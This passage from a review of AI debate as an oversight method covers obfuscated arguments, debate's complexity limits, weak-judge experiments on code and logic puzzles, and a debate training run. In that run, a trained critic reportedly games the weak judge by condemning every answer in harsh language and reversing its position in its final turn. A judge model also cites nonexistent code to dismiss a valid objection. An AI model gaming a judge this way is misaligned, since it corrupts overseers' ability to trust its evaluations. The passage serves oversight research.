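Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics questions, giving the agents a calculator and the judge none. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tested, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The calculator gave the agents a small advantage in ability, since the judge saw the whole question but could not do the sums as reliably. The experiment used only one judge model and the researchers called it a demonstration, so it is modest evidence for debate outside hidden-text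 tasks.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The OpenAI team that ran debates between people in 2019 also tried questions about hidden texts, but settled on physics puzzles, partly because they involve concepts unfamiliar to the judge. In one puzzle, the judge must decide what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The judge can see the whole one-sentence question but may not understand displacement well enough to answer it.

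These debates exposed a problem that Irving and colleagues' theory had ruled out by assumption. In one of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. If her count is wrong and she splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, at least one of those must be wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without counting anything large. But Bob must know which half is wrong every time, and he does only because the theory gives both agents unlimited computing power.

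*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when the honest debater doesn't know which of the liar's claims is false. In a variant of their example, the liar says that a number is prime. A quick test proves that it isn't, but it is the product of two primes so large that nobody can factor it. The liar divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into two parts that are equally likely to contain it, and claims that neither part contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these two claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess which part to dispute, and the liar then divides that part in the same way. After ten rounds, the chance that the honest debater is still disputing a false claim is 1 in 1,024.

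Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long, flawed argument in which almost every step anyone checks turns out to be correct. To the judge, it looks much like a sound argument. If the honest debater says there must be a flaw somewhere, the liar can say the same about the honest argument.

The researchers did not think the example with primes would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Some honest arguments already had 20 to 30 steps when they were less than half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. It is less clear how common the problem is. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied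 that they had not tested this systematically.

The problem comes from the difference in ability. A physicist may know the answer because a certain approach has worked many times before. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to replace that experience with a long series of small steps, and may not be able to spot a mistake in someone else's series. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same difficulty for computer programs, where an AI's calculation can be short while the version a person could check is too long for the AI to write out.

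Debate loses much of its theoretical advantage if the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could then trust answers only to problems in a class called MA, roughly those for which someone can write out a full proof that the judge can check with the help of random sampling. MA is close to NP, which a single agent could already reach, and probably far short of PSPACE. Amplification has a similar weakness, because H may split a question into subquestions that X cannot answer.

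The digit game cannot produce an obfuscated argument. The players' only claims are the digits they name, and the judge reads the pixels in a single step, so there is no chain of reasoning in which to hide a flaw. In the cat-or-dog game and the hidden-story debates, a liar can make false claims, but the honest debater can identify them using the same access to the photograph or story that gives both debaters their advantage over the judge.

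Researchers have since looked for rules that protect the honest debater. An abstract published by AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes the problem as a strategy that takes the dishonest debater little effort but forces the honest one to work much harder. One commenter on a later set of rules admired the mathematics but did not think it changed much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into smaller ones.

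### A weaker judge on code and logic

In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates in which the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, independently assessed whether the answer was correct and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the model that had produced the answer.

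The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Debaters and their accuracy alone | Judge and its accuracy alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 61% | Opus 4.5, 29% | 15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 14.0 points |
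| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 points |

The size of the difference in ability does not explain these results. In two of the code pairings, the debater was nine points better than the judge at solving problems, yet one judge gained 14 points from debate and the other gained almost nothing.

Two other conditions fitted the results better. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a separate skill from producing them. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, judges did some of their own checking in at least 91% of the debates they got right. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it tended to summarise the critic instead.

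One of the successful debates shows how a critic can help with reasoning. The problem asks for a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and pointed out that with three points the total must be at least 5, so a request for 3 is impossible, yet the program would not reject it. The judge checked this itself and changed its verdict.

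The judge had all the necessary information from the start but had not tried that case. The critic reduced a judgement about the whole program to a small calculation, much as a revealed pixel shows what colour an animal's eye is. In a failed debate, the judge gpt-oss-20B received an equally good objection, that a program gave the wrong output when n was zero, but rejected it by describing a nonexistent line of code for that case.

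Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, scores with and without the later replies were statistically indistinguishable, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Once a judge had checked a specific objection, further argument seldom changed its verdict. These were short tasks where one counterexample is enough to reject an answer, so the result is weak evidence about disputes that need several steps to narrow down.

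Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so their explanation of why some judges benefited may not hold for other pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank when they gave the judge a simpler prompt, though it remained significant. They measured only whether the judge's labels were right and did not train a model on them.

### Training the debaters

Another team did train models through debate, and described the work in a 2026 research update on LessWrong. A proposer answered competition mathematics questions and a critic attacked the answers. Both were copies of a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each answer was right. The judge's verdicts were the only reward, so the debaters were not trained on the correct answers. The researchers let the proposer choose its answer, as in the 2018 proposal, instead of assigning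 it a side.

They also trained one proposer without a critic and another directly on whether its answers were correct. With the weak judge, the proposers trained by debate were more accurate than the one trained without a critic but less accurate than the one trained on correctness. When they replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters, the methods gave similar results, because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training.

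In the longer version, the debates got worse in one respect because the critic learned to condemn every answer in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and then called the answer incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge was rejecting many more correct answers, and its accuracy fell while selection accuracy continued to rise.

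The researchers suggested that the proposer had a reason to give its best answer even when rejection was likely. They blamed the critic's behaviour on the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting the answer rejected and gave it the last word. The pixel players could also exploit a judge's mistakes, but not through tone. The plotted results come from a single run of each method, and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. They found the results encouraging but did not claim to have shown that debate was better.

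Mathematics may also be an awkward subject for this test. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic can therefore expose a real flaw without showing that the answer is wrong.

Training against an opponent may help even when the debaters can't reply to each other. Arnesen and colleagues trained some models to argue for only one turn, so neither debater could respond to the other. Judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-turn ones. But they were more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained separately as consultants, even when both were judged on one speech for each answer. Competing against an opponent had apparently taught the models to make more useful arguments.

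### Which tasks the digit result extends to

The 2018 result has carried over best to tasks where the judge lacks evidence that a short extract can supply. When people debated about stories the judge could not read, judges were more accurate than when they heard from a single consultant, in large part, it seems, because a debater could quote what the other side left out. Searching a long document or a large codebase for a particular fact is a similar task.

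When the judge can see everything, debate has helped if the critic could point to something small that the judge was able and willing to check, as is often possible with programs and logic puzzles. This support for debate comes from the later experiments. The digit game gave no reason to expect this result, because its judge had no reasoning to check.

Questions that call for expertise are harder to classify, because an expert has both more facts and better judgement than a layperson. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the people who judged debates about discoveries became more accurate, but their scores cannot show whether they had learned a missing fact or followed an argument they could not have made themselves.

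The physics debates between people are still the closest tests of long arguments that rest on an expert's experience. In those debates, the honest debater often could not find the flaw. To test for this problem, experimenters need two debaters who are each unsure about parts of the argument, and questions whose answers the experimenters can still check. They cannot test for it by hiding an image or a story from the judge.
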